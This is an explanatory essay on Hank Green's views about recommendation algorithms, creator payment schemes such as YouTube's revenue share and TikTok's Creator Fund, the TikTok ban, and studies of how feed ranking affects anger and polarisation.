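# Hank Green on recommendation algorithms, tech platforms and the attention economy

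## Hank Green and the platforms he works on, 2007–2021

Hank Green is an American science communicator, novelist and businessman who has made YouTube videos since January 2007. He persistently criticizes the companies that distribute his work, mostly for their recommendation algorithms, the software that YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms use to choose what each user sees and in what order. Green argues that these algorithms reward whatever holds attention, whether or not anybody learns from it, and that creators (people who make videos and posts for online platforms, often for a living) depend on software they cannot inspect.

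Green had worked on the internet for about ten years before he came to YouTube. He told the lawyer and podcaster Anita Sharma, in *Hank Green* (2026), that he had a website with real visitors in 1996 or 1997, while still in high school, and later a blog that barely paid the bills. According to O'Reilly's *Interview with Hank Green (vlogbrothers)*, he and his brother John, the novelist, then decided to stop writing, emailing and texting each other for all of 2007 and make daily video blogs instead. Their channel, Vlogbrothers, still runs, and several businesses grew up around it. These include VidCon, a conference for online creators that the brothers started and sold to the media company Viacom, and DFTBA, Green's company, which sells creators' merchandise. In 2012 the brothers founded Complexly, the studio behind the educational shows SciShow and Crash Course. By November 2024 those two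 channels had 8 million and 16 million subscribers, and Green had another 8 million followers on TikTok, according to On the Media's *How Hank Green Makes the Truth Go Viral*. He therefore knows the platforms as both a performer and an employer.

In the early years, he expected the internet to do good more or less by itself. In *How to Fix the Internet*, an essay for Time magazine, Green (2026) wrote, "For a long time, I thought the internet would immediately make society better." He recalls expecting that more connections between people would lead to more empathy, the old gatekeepers would fall, and curiosity would be rewarded more often. When On the Media asked what he had not known in 2007, he said it was how easily people could use the internet for evil. In Briefly's *Why YouTuber Hank Green Turned Down More Money*, he recalled thinking that YouTube and social media were going to be "such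 clear goods".

Green shared these recollections at least seventeen years after the fact, and he had a before-and-after story to tell. But the setting he describes makes the optimism easy to believe. He told Sharma that YouTube paid him nothing at first and brought him little status, and that people helped each other freely because nobody had much to lose. He still had some of that hope in 2023. Kane's *YouTube star Hank Green's predictions about the future of the internet* reports that he compared the internet that year to the printing press, which brought on a bloody period in Europe but which nobody now wants to abolish.

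### How a recommendation algorithm works

Platforms keep many details of their algorithms private, but the general method is known, and it differs less between the large platforms than their users tend to think. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructed it in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using research papers, company documentation and the files that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Facebook.

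Recommendation algorithms rely on records of users' behaviour. YouTube logs which videos a person watches and for how long, what they search for, which channels they subscribe to, what they like or dismiss, and how they answer surveys about videos they have seen. YouTube says its system learns from more than 80 billion such signals every day. Narayanan roughly estimated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of what comes up, leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

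When that person opens the app, the software has to choose videos from an enormous catalogue almost instantly. Scoring every video would take too long, so a fast, rough filter first cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates.

A slower, more thorough model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, based on how similar people responded to similar videos. People count as similar if they have watched many of the same videos, and videos count as similar if many of the same people have watched them. One common technique gives every user and video a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions and treats closeness as a sign of likely interest. Green gave Sharma a lay version of this as the defence he would expect from the platforms, in which the algorithm has no category for travel or politics, only regions of a space where certain people and videos sit. That defence somewhat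 understates the role of content. YouTube says its system also recognises the topics a viewer favours, and Narayanan notes that platforms increasingly use judgements about content as inputs, such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech.

The predictions then have to become one number per candidate. In Narayanan's account, YouTube's main number is expected watch time, which one can write as:

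expected minutes = chance of a click × minutes watched after a click

A video with a 10 percent chance of a click and eight minutes of viewing afterwards would score 0.8. Platforms built around posts usually add up several kinds of engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as likes, comments and shares:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Here each P is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is a weight that sets how much that reaction counts. The platform sorts the candidates by score, makes some corrections (such as preventing one creator from filling the whole screen) and displays the result. The user watches, skips or leaves, and the platform adds that reaction to the records it uses to train the model.

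Newer systems do the same job with different methods. *PLUM* (2025) describes a recommender that engineers adapted from a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and trained on YouTube data. It takes a single string containing the viewer's watch history, some facts about the viewer and the video now playing, and predicts the next video out of billions. The training examples are the videos people watched next, filtered by signals of engagement and satisfaction. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its main feed (the stream of items it selects for each user) in January 2026, and PPC Land reported that learned predictions had replaced the older system's hand-written rules. According to the description X published with the code, the final step is still a weighted combination of engagement probabilities.

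The software is weak at predicting what one person will do at a given moment. On most platforms, Narayanan writes, people engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5 percent. The predictions are much better across millions of people, and he attributes both their usefulness and their danger to this.

### Minutes in place of benefit

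To illustrate Green's worry, suppose a platform's model predicts that a viewer will watch video A for 6 minutes and video B for 4. She would learn little from A and more from B. A ranker that uses only predicted watch time would put A first. The predictions could be accurate, and the platform would still rank the video that teaches her less above the other.

Watch time is used here as a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case benefit to the viewer. Often this does no harm. If she would watch B for 7 minutes, the same ranker would put B first and she would get the better video. The harm comes when the video she would watch longest is not the one that would benefit her most, and a table of watch times doesn't show when that happens.

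A ranking could also score learning. If A gets 2 points for learning and B gets 8, and each point counts as much as w minutes, then A scores 6 + 2w and B scores 4 + 8w, so B wins when w is greater than one third. It is hard to work out the 2 and the 8 for every video and every viewer before the page loads. When On the Media's Micah Loewinger suggested to Green that algorithms do not seem to value truth, Green replied, "How would you program that in? I mean, even if you wanted to." Narayanan similarly argues that a platform may want contented users who come back for years but has no good way to trace that outcome to a single recommendation, whereas it sees a click or a skip at once.

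YouTube has already had to replace one proxy, the likelihood of a click, which it used to rank videos until 2012. Creators responded to that ranking with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube switched to watch time because a viewer who leaves after ten seconds adds almost nothing to it. Today the company says its goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction, and it uses the surveys to check the second. A ranker that uses only watch time is therefore a simplification of how YouTube now works. Still, people can be quite satisfied with a video that taught them nothing, or taught them something false, so the surveys are a better but still imperfect measure of a video's value to viewers.

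Viewing time also remains a standard measure of success in the industry. *DaV-Gen* (2026) reports a week-long trial of a new search system on millions of users of a large video provider, and the first result it lists is a 2.09 percent rise in time spent per user. *DualGR* (2025), a paper on short-video recommendation, gives watch time, number of views and diversity as examples of what a recommendation system should maximise.

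### Why TikTok was good at finding new creators

TikTok's main product is a feed that plays one full-screen video after another, so users swipe past what they dislike instead of choosing from a list. Green adopted it early. By August 2022 he had been posting there for more than two years and described himself as "a straight up TikToker" to Patel (2022), in *Why Hank Green can't quit YouTube for TikTok*. He remembers about three years when failure on the app had no consequences and unknown people found audiences fast.

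Green told Sharma that TikTok had better data about what people wanted to discover, and he credits that data rather than an unusually clever algorithm. By his rough figures, someone who watches 5 YouTube videos in an hour gives YouTube about 50 data points, while someone who watches 500 TikTok videos in the same time gives TikTok about 5,000.

These numbers are illustrative. Green assumes ten data points per video on both platforms, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from the number of videos, and 500 an hour leaves about seven seconds for each. In 2022 he had given Patel a lower ratio of perhaps 20 TikToks in the time it takes to watch one YouTube video. Narayanan's assumptions about video length and skipping imply roughly 360 videos an hour if skipping takes no time. Green's tally also omits the videos people ignore on YouTube, which the company records too. But ignoring a thumbnail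 shows only how someone reacted to a title and a picture, while swiping away from a TikTok after three seconds is a reaction to the video itself.

The direction of his claim looks right, and it fits Narayanan's view that TikTok's "secret sauce" is a myth and that the platform really depends on records of behaviour. But data isn't the whole explanation.

TikTok's design helped newcomers too. Its feed gives little weight to whom a user follows, so a creator with no followers can compete with one who has millions. Narayanan also singles out TikTok's emphasis on exploration, which means showing people unfamiliar kinds of video to find out whether they like them. Because the videos are short, a bad guess wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time.

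The same design makes a creator's results erratic. Narayanan cites a 2022 study which found that an account's most popular TikTok had, on average, 64 times as many views as its median one, compared with 40 times on YouTube. Green still sees discovery as a real benefit. He told Sharma that some people he now works with would never have had careers without it, then corrected himself to say they would have had different careers.

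### YouTube's 55 percent

Green's company needed income as well as an audience. YouTube began sharing advertising money with creators in 2007, the year he arrived. It uses a revenue share, which gives creators a fixed percentage of what their own content earns. On ordinary long videos, YouTube pays the creator 55 percent of net advertising revenue and keeps 45 percent. On Shorts, YouTube's swipe feed, creators get 45 percent of the revenue that YouTube allocates to them. Creators' income therefore varies with advertising revenue, and YouTube guarantees no minimum. TikTok's Creator Fund, by contrast, divided a pool of fixed size among its participants.

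This was attractive to an educational studio because a chemistry course could earn advertising money without its presenter selling anything, and a larger audience generally meant a larger payment. YouTube's search and recommendations supplied much of that audience. In 2022 Complexly employed about 50 people, and Green told Patel that up to a third of its money came directly from YouTube. He said he could not leave YouTube, either culturally or economically, and that he felt "a little like a citizen" of it.

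Advertising alone was never enough to fund Crash Course, which also relied on grants, direct ad sales and crowdfunding. Green thought crowdfunding was its largest source of money. In The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026), he said that he could live off his personal channel, but that ad revenue could not cover scripted, fact-checked videos of classroom quality. He and John owned all of Complexly until they turned it into a nonprofit in 2026, so for most of his career YouTube's terms affected his own wealth as well as his employees' jobs. He calls himself "the most biased person you can talk to about YouTube" because, he says, the company has treated him well and has often responded to his criticism.

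The revenue share also ties a creator's income to the proxy objective. Advertisers pay for views and viewing time, so if video A from the invented example attracts more of both, it will usually earn more than video B, no matter how much B teaches. For a time, YouTube paid extra for educational work, including videos for children of about 8 to 12, an age group that Green says few funders serve. SciShow Kids began with that money, but the payments have since stopped.

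## Creator pay, dependence and the TikTok ban since 2022

YouTube's revenue share pays creators more when the platform earns more. In January 2022, Green argued in a 25-minute video, "So… TikTok Sucks", that TikTok's Creator Fund did the opposite. "When TikTok becomes more successful, TikTokers become less successful," he said. Tubefilter quoted the line in the headline of *Hank Green Has A Problem With TikTok's Creator Fund*.

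Green had helped promote the fund. TikTok announced it in August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, the app's Chinese parent company, to sell to American businesses. According to Platformer's *How creator funds fall short for creators*, Green gave TikTok a testimonial for a press release and praised how easily creators could join and leave the fund. About a year and a half later, he could judge the fund by what it had paid him.

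### How a fixed pool thins out

The fund paid creators in the United States about $200 million a year, or roughly $550,000 a day. If TikTok divides that money by views, then:

pay per 1,000 views = daily pool ÷ (paid views that day ÷ 1,000)

If creators in the fund together got 10 billion views a day (an invented figure), each 1,000 views would earn 5.5 cents. If the total doubled to 20 billion, each 1,000 would earn 2.75 cents. A creator whose own views grew by half over the same period would earn a quarter less, and one whose views doubled would earn the same as before.

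Suppose TikTok earns 30 cents in advertising for every 1,000 views and gives creators 55 percent, as YouTube does on long videos. If daily views double from 10 billion to 20 billion, creators still get 16.5 cents per 1,000 views, and their combined income rises from $1.65 million to $3.3 million a day. With the fixed pool, their share of the advertising money would fall from about 18 percent to about 9 percent.

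Green's own earnings followed this pattern, falling from 5 cents per 1,000 views in 2020 to 2.5 cents by early 2022, although his audience had grown. The fixed pool alone could explain a drop of that size, but a change in TikTok's formula might also have cut his rate. TikTok did not publish the formula, and Green could only guess that it used watch time. Other creators complained too, including Victoria Paris, who had 1.3 million followers. She posted a chart showing that her TikTok earnings had fallen by two-thirds in a year, though her total earnings also depended on how many views her videos got.

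Green then estimated what TikTok could afford. He asked his followers how often they saw ads, and their answers averaged one ad for every ten videos. An advertising campaign he had bought on the app cost him $3 to $6 per 1,000 views of the ad. Together these figures imply that TikTok took in 30 to 60 cents per 1,000 video views. YouTube's 55 percent of the lower figure would be about 16 cents, more than six times what he was getting. (Platformer reported the one-sixth as a comparison with his actual YouTube income, but the arithmetic fits Tubefilter's version, in which even 16 cents is much less than YouTube pays.)

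Green's estimate of TikTok's revenue relies on thin evidence, a poll of his own followers and the price of one campaign, but it would have to be more than six times too high for 2.5 cents to match YouTube's percentage. Both outlets compared the fund with ByteDance's $58 billion in revenue for 2021, which is less useful because it covers the parent company's whole business, not just TikTok in America.

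### Whether a fund could work

One practical reason TikTok used a fund is that it runs ads between videos, so no single creator can claim the money from a particular ad. This arrangement also spares creators a problem they have had on YouTube, where, from 2016, brands found their ads running on offensive videos and pulled their spending. Creators call these episodes "Adpocalypses". Green says the first one affected creators' ad rates for years, and that YouTube ended up with a hugely complicated moderation system to decide which videos deserve which ads.

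Two weeks after the video, Tubefilter's *So, TikTok's Creator Fund Has A Major Flaw* (2022) asked whether funds could be good for creators at all. It drew on Green's interview with the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, where his answer was mostly yes. He called funds a "super smart" idea because a platform can tie the money to whatever it wants to encourage. It could pay more for a creator's first million views than for the second million, which come more easily, or more for videos that cause less controversy. He said that advertisers make that decision on YouTube.

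Green objected to the pool's fixed size. He expected TikTok to change something, and said in advance that raising the pool to $300 million would not solve the problem. Pay per view would still fall as views grew. A pool of $300 million comes to about $820,000 a day. At a hypothetical 20 billion views a day, that would raise pay from 2.75 cents to 4.1 cents per 1,000 views, but at 30 billion, pay would be back to about 2.7 cents. Green and Brownlee both leaned towards a pool that grows with TikTok's advertising revenue but is still divided by views.

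*Hank Green slams TikTok's Creator Fund* reported that Green renewed his request for a cut of revenue on Twitter in June 2022, after a forecast that TikTok would take in $12 billion that year. That August he told Patel that he hated creator funds and that everyone else should too. His tone had probably changed more than his view since he spoke to Brownlee. Taken literally, the remark contradicts what he said then, but he was joking about how people talk on Twitter, and he had already told Brownlee that a fund needed a percentage of revenue.

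TikTok closed its Creator Fund in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 16 December 2023. Its replacement, the Creativity Program, paid only for videos longer than 60 seconds, according to *TikTok is killing its $2 billion Creator Fund* (Sternlicht, 2023). Members of the new programme said they were making thousands of dollars a month. A comedian named Beutow told Fortune (2023) that the money had been "a helpful chunk of change—for the first time", but inconsistent.

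Some creators therefore earned more, but only if they stopped making the very short videos that TikTok was known for. Green did not get the fixed percentage he had asked for, as Sternlicht describes the new payments as bonuses for viral videos. A percentage alone would not have guaranteed much, since TikTok had also tried sharing advertising revenue through a programme called Pulse, and creators in it received less than $5 for millions of views. There is no good evidence that Green's video caused the change. Some creators suspected that TikTok paid well for longer videos to compete with YouTube.

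### The swipe feed

Green thought the app's design also weakened creators. He argued this in a June 2022 keynote for VidCon, which he posted online because he had caught COVID. Tubefilter's *Hank Green says "the curse of the swipe" is upon us* describes the triangle he used, with the platform at the top and creators and audience at the bottom corners. Television networks in the 1990s held nearly all the power, since viewers had perhaps 100 channels and could not skip the ads. YouTube gave some of that power to viewers by showing fewer ads, and some to creators by sharing revenue.

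In Green's account, the swipe feed shifts power back to the platform, which now makes the choices that viewers and creators used to share. On YouTube, creators present their videos with a title and a thumbnail, and viewers pick from the videos on the screen. Green told Sharma that a title is a promise, and that a video that doesn't deliver on it is clickbait. On TikTok, viewers can reject a video only after it starts, so the creator has about a second, and no title, to persuade them not to swipe.

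The difference is one of degree, because YouTube's algorithm also selects the thumbnails a viewer can pick from. Green called the swipe "primarily good for audience", so good that people would like it as much as some drugs, and he expected platforms to need a feature telling users to stop.

Green argued that TikTok's model would hurt creators. He told Yurieff (2023), in *Why Hank Green Won't Lobby for TikTok*, that a video of a minute or less leaves little room for advertising, and that users would not tolerate an ad they could not swipe away. He thought this problem with ad formats could be solved, but he was more pessimistic about loyalty between TikTok and its creators. Because TikTok can make an unknown person famous, he said, it can give a 22-year-old attention in return for about six months of videos, until that person burns out or wants to earn enough to buy lunch. TikTok can then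 replace them with another, since there are, as far as he could tell, "an infinite number of 22-year-olds".

Green's argument is about bargaining power, and he gave no figures for how long careers on TikTok last. If creators were so easy to replace, TikTok would have had little reason to start paying thousands of dollars a month for longer videos. The company may be able to replace people who make short clips much more easily than people who can hold an audience for several minutes.

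Creators also find it hard to use their reach on TikTok to build an audience elsewhere and become less dependent on the platform. Green explained why in Hard Fork's *A.I. at Your Jobs + Hank Green Talks TikTok + Deepfake High School* (2024). A video that asks viewers to sign up for a newsletter or follow a podcast is usually a bit less engaging than the creator's other work. As a rough illustration, he said such a video might get 60,000 views instead of 100,000 on YouTube, but 3,000 instead of 300,000 on TikTok, because TikTok's algorithm is so sensitive to small differences in how much people like something. He still said that if he were starting again he would probably start on TikTok, since it is "bad at everything except discovery".

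He doesn't think YouTube is free of this problem. He told Patel that people now live much of their lives in "corporate autocracies", which they put up with partly because they can leave, though his own businesses could not. He thought a platform's employees, advertisers and biggest creators could put some pressure on it. His example was Instagram, which was facing a backlash that summer for becoming too much like TikTok. Kim Kardashian was among those complaining, and Green called her "basically like an oligarch of Instagram". He thought creators with less influence should build closer relationships with individual viewers, which would free them from the algorithm to some extent.

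### The casino and the weather

By 2024 Green had a more basic complaint about TikTok, that he did not know what it paid him. He told Hard Fork in May that his earnings dashboard had not updated since January. "It thinks I'm British," he said. "It's paying me in pounds." He had this problem despite a huge following and contacts inside the company. He blamed disorganisation, and said that people who suspect TikTok of an elaborate plan overestimate how well it is run. His experience is weak evidence of how TikTok pays other creators, but a creator who can't see the payments can't check whether they are fair or decide whether the next video is worth making.

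Green thinks Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, makes creators' pay unpredictable on purpose. He told Sharma in 2026 that he would suddenly make a lot of money on Instagram's short videos, then open the app and find a bonus offer for getting a certain number of extra views. He compared this to a casino. Slot machines keep people playing by paying out at irregular intervals, and he believes Meta wants creators to have the same kind of "intermittent rewards".

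A bonus rewards views differently from a revenue share. Suppose a platform offers $500 for reaching a million views. A creator who stops at 950,000 gets nothing, so the last 50,000 views are worth the whole $500 and the creator has a strong incentive to post one more video. With a revenue share, those 50,000 views would earn roughly as much as any other 50,000. YouTube income also goes up and down, but creators know the payment rule in advance. Green's experience can't show what Meta intended, but the incentive to post one more video would exist regardless of the company's intent.

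In the same interview he seemed much more relaxed about algorithms. He said other creators complain that a platform isn't rewarding their work, but to him platforms are "just the weather". If YouTube rewards watch time, he works out how to make longer videos that viewers will still enjoy. He immediately added that he shouldn't always think this way, because he knows people at the companies and can give them feedback. Later he said that ranking was not "values neutral", because YouTube and TikTok decide what to do with their data and could reward something else.

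These two positions are compatible if they apply to different people. A creator with a video to upload today can't change the ranking and has to plan around it, but the staff who set its target can. Green's way of working makes the staff's choice of target more important, because if thousands of creators adapt to whatever a platform rewards, the target will shape what all of them make.

The comparison with the weather is inexact, because companies sometimes give way when people complain. Green has acted on that belief by urging creators, in his Creator Fund video, to organise and speak up about their earnings. But most creators don't know anyone at YouTube or TikTok, so the comparison fits their situation better than his.

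### Banning TikTok

Green has harshly criticised TikTok's pay, but he has not said that he wanted the government to ban the app. His comments on a ban are mostly about issues other than pay.

In April 2023 Montana, where Green lives, was on its way to becoming the first state to ban TikTok. Green believed he had more TikTok followers than anyone else in the state, and the company had asked him to speak up for it. It had already brought many creators to Washington to lobby. "No, I can't lobby for TikTok," he told Yurieff. "I don't feel good about it." He said he did not understand the problems between the United States and China and never would, because he was a biochemist. He did not endorse a ban either. He called the situation "a pickle" and said TikTok's competitors could not replace the culture that people had made on it.

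Montana passed its law in May. It was to take effect on 1 January 2024, with fines of $10,000 a day for TikTok or an app store each time someone opened or downloaded the app. According to *Montana's TikTok ban 'wields a sledgehammer' to First Amendment rights, creators say* (Guzman, 2023), Green said he had received hundreds of press inquiries and mostly sent reporters to experts in constitutional law. He gave at least one interview about the ban, to David Pierce for The Verge's *Montana bans TikTok. Also, FREE TV*. He tweeted that he used platforms because he thought his content was good, not because he thought the platforms were. Guzman took this as a dig at Twitter under Elon Musk, so the tweet is poor evidence of what Green thought about the law.

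Five TikTok creators sued over Montana's TikTok ban, arguing mainly that it violated their freedom of speech. The federal judge Donald Molloy blocked the law a month before it was due to take effect, as Huddleston and Hopp (2023) recount in *Court's reversal of Montana's TikTok ban should be a warning*. NetChoice, a technology trade group that had filed a brief in the case, quoted him as writing that the ban "oversteps state power". His order was a preliminary injunction, which stops a law while the case continues. Lawfare explained that the order meant the challengers had shown they were likely to win.

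Congress then passed a national law, which President Biden signed in April 2024. The New Yorker's *The TikTok Ban Is "a Vast Overreach, Rooted in Hypocrisy"* (2024) reported that the law required app stores to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it to an approved buyer, and that TikTok sued. Creators disagreed about a ban. Tess Barclay, a social media consultant with more than 135,000 TikTok followers, was ultimately fine with one, according to Sternlicht's *Some TikTok creators surprisingly support a TikTok ban to protect national security* (2024).

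On Hard Fork that May, Green said he felt "very conflicted" about the law and was glad the choice was not his, though he would "definitely do it different". He was firm that people who saw no First Amendment problem were wrong, because the law was about speech. He asked listeners to imagine the government telling them that their town could no longer exist.

He also thought there was a real problem to solve. Spending time on TikTok changes how people see the world, he said, and the algorithm determines both what they see and what creators make. But he did not think the problem was specific to TikTok, which was perhaps "a little bit worse" than YouTube and Facebook because those companies had already been through it. He hoped people would solve it by getting better at recognising manipulation, without the government "infringing upon the speech of Americans".

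That is the closest he came to opposing the federal law, and it went further than anything he had told Yurieff a year earlier. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since in 2023 he was explaining why he would not speak for a company and in 2024 he was discussing what a ban would do to its users. He never offered TikTok's treatment of creators as a reason to ban it. When the Hard Fork host Casey Newton suggested that poor treatment might explain why creators had been so quiet, Green agreed that many resented the company's request for help but said plenty of others were very upset about the law.

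The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, as Hard Fork's *Goodbye TikTok, Ni Hao RedNote?* (2025) reported. TikTok still survived in the United States. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app, with ByteDance keeping a minority stake. The Vergecast's *Truth and AI in Minneapolis* (2026) described the result as "both the same and very different from the old TikTok".

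## What feeds reward: his argument about attention, 2024–2026

Green's broadest complaint applies to any feed, whoever owns it. He made this argument in his Time essay in May 2026, four months after TikTok's American app changed owners. The internet gave people many lifetimes' worth of good information, he wrote, but once content was unlimited, what mattered most was how easy each piece was to pay attention to. Creators made a profession of producing the easiest pieces, each trying to be harder to ignore than the rest. Recommendation algorithms then became part of what he calls an arms race, because they "amplify even the tiniest difference" in how well something holds attention.

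Small differences can become large ones if a feed tests videos over and over. Suppose a platform shows two new videos to 100 people each, then keeps enlarging each audience according to how well the last group watched. One video doubles its audience every round. The other is slightly more gripping and multiplies it by 2.2. After ten rounds the first reaches about 102,000 people and the second about 266,000, so an edge of 10 percent has become one of about 160 percent. (The numbers are invented, and real feeds are messier.)

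In the last step of the essay's argument, Green says that paying attention is not the same as understanding and often conflicts with it. What holds attention tends to be simple, so the feed fills with "Heroes and villains. Panic and certainty." In an interview with Slate that Briefly excerpted, he compared the internet to food. He said people need both, but some food is bad for them, and one kind is "very hard to ignore".

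Green also wrote that information put through social media "always comes out worse", but his own work contradicts this. SciShow once repeated a story that avocados have such big pits because giant ground sloths used to swallow them, then made a video saying the evidence was flimsy. Green told On the Media in 2024 that the correction was SciShow's most popular video that month. Attention and understanding can go together, and his argument depends only on the weaker claim that they often don't.

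### The tricks he shares

In the same interview, the host Micah Loewinger asked Green about Dylan Page, who calls himself News Daddy and had more than 13 million followers on TikTok. Page opened one video by saying that no one was talking about its subject. Green knew the hook well, and laughed at people who use it for stories the press is already covering. He attributed Page's success to "a billion little tricks" and added, "I use some of these tricks too." He called Page a kindred spirit because both are obsessed with what makes the numbers go up.

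Loewinger suggested that confusion is also useful, because viewers leave once they have satisfied their curiosity. A creator who explains something clearly in the first ten seconds gives them a reason to leave, so attention and understanding can conflict.

Green has said that this affects his choice of subjects. He told Sharma that the videos he thinks are important can be harder to present in a way that gets clicks, and that he may spend a long time on the problem, then give up and make something easy instead. He usually gets round this by finding a topic people will click on and using it to tell the story he wanted to tell anyway, often about how scientists worked something out. He was proud of one such video, "Why do AA batteries still suck?"

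Some of the pressure on Green has little to do with ranking. Videos in which he just talks do "way better" for the work involved than SciShow or Crash Course, whose staff do a lot of primary research. He thinks this is because people find it easier to trust a person than an institution. He also avoids some subjects he understands, such as Elon Musk, to avoid alienating Musk's fans or his critics. Loewinger worried about what would happen to the news if creators with that policy replaced journalists. Green said he hadn't thought of that, and agreed it was another way the change was bad for public information. A different algorithm would not remove this problem, because any creator who depends on a large and varied audience has a reason to avoid subjects that divide it.

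### Silos, rage bait and X

Sharma complained to Green that platforms show people only politics they already agree with. Green replied that this happens because the algorithms are very good at working out what keeps people watching. According to Sharma's transcript, he said the companies are not "putting us in silos because their algorithms are bad". On this view, better engineering would make the silos worse, and breaking them up would be less profitable for YouTube.

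He then described a cycle that could damage TikTok. If the viewers who stay are the ones most open to rage bait and fear bait, creators will need more of both to get views, and more of the calmer viewers will leave. This can happen without anyone's taste changing. For example, if 40 of 100 viewers respond to rage bait and 20 of the others quit, the responsive group grows from 40 percent of the audience to 50 percent, and creators have more reason to provoke them. Green offered this as a potential problem and gave no figures on who was leaving.

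Sharma thought it was already the story of X. Green was more generous, saying that plenty of people still find the site useful, including him. He reads what oncologists say there about new cancer drugs for a book he is writing. But when he keeps scrolling he finds footage of war and other real violence, and he said there was "a pretty high chance that I'm gonna watch a human die". His experience can't show whether those videos reached him because of X's ranking, its moderation or its remaining users.

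### Whether people want what they get

Green also presented the platforms' defence that they give people what they want. He imagined them saying that it would be strange to know what people would choose and show them something else for a social purpose, and that Congress wouldn't like it either.

He has some sympathy for this. He told Sharma that, apart from bots, an algorithm's inputs are human decisions, mostly whether people clicked and kept watching. He also thinks the system is "a lot better" than the old gatekeepers at finding out what people want to watch. Television executives would never have guessed that so many people wanted cultural analysis or odd sports statistics, yet such videos get perhaps 600,000 views, which he said would be huge for a TV show. He admitted that the system leaves some good people undiscovered.

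Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested part of this defence on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order.

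The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical tweet in the chronological set was from the average). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm also picked more tweets that were hostile to one political side or the other, and its selection made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

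When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political choices 0.18 lower. These ratings weakly support the platforms' defence for tweets in general but contradict it for political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Together, these findings are good evidence for Green's claim that holding attention is different from giving people something they value, though the study didn't measure how accurate the tweets were or what readers learned.

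The same study complicates his point about silos. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had asked to see. The re-sorted tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile to political opponents. But the drops in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may therefore choose a silo deliberately, and a platform that followed their stated preferences more closely could strengthen that silo. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and 20 tweets is a small pool to choose from.

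### Silos without a clever algorithm

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 artificial users. A large language model played each one, using a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users posted, reposted and followed one another over 10,000 steps, and they sorted themselves by party. On average, about 92 percent of follows stayed within a group, which gives a separation score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that nobody follows anyone from another group.

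The basic version of this experiment had a crude algorithm, though some accounts say it had none. It filled half of each user's ten-post timeline with strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. When Larooij and Törnberg instead filled that half with strangers' posts in chronological order, the partisan sorting did not improve, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger.

The simulation does give some support to Green's claim about amplification, though. The most-followed user had an average of 203 followers with the popularity boost and 56 without it, while the average user had 6.9 in both versions. The crude ranking concentrated attention on a few accounts, much as his essay describes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations, a chronological feed spread users' engagement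 more evenly among the accounts they already followed.

Language models are odd stand-ins for people, because they were trained on a great deal of text about partisan behaviour online and may simply reproduce it. But there are other reasons to doubt that silos need a sophisticated feed. Powell (2026), in *Friday Field Notes*, summarises an argument by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi that ordinary search engines are enough. People search for support for what they already believe, and they find it because so many others have published it and linked to it.

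Green told On the Media that "the biggest bias in media is toward a cool story." In the same interview, he gave an example from outside the feeds, the claim that people eat a credit card's worth of plastic every week. He said it began as a background statistic in a journal article. A university's press staff picked it out because it was the most interesting thing there, and news outlets copied it from one another because people clicked on it.

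These cases show that silos and bad information can arise without a recommendation algorithm. They don't show how much worse an algorithm makes them, but they are evidence against his remark to Sharma that the platforms' harmful effects "all directly follow" from their incentives.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Ranking's effect on people's opinions is harder to show than its effect on what they see. Researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others and showed others less from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected polarisation. On X, Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, people who moved to the algorithmic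 feed became more active and shifted towards conservative positions, while moving the other way had no comparable effect. Neither group changed how much it disliked the other party.

More targeted changes have done a little better. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts lower in people's X feeds for ten days. People rated their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 degrees.

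*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports that result, also describes a larger test of the method. The researchers' extension reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025, around the American presidential election. They compared five rankings with the platforms' own. One lifted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another added articles from 95 credible news organisations.

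Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in America, where the gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year for decades. Green assumes that a better feed would hold less of users' attention. Time spent did fall slightly on two of the three sites, by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but it rose by about 19 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences.

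They did not learn more about the news either, and news knowledge is the outcome in these experiments closest to the understanding Green cares about. Showing people better posts may not be enough to inform them. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so anyone who also used a phone still saw the ordinary feed there.

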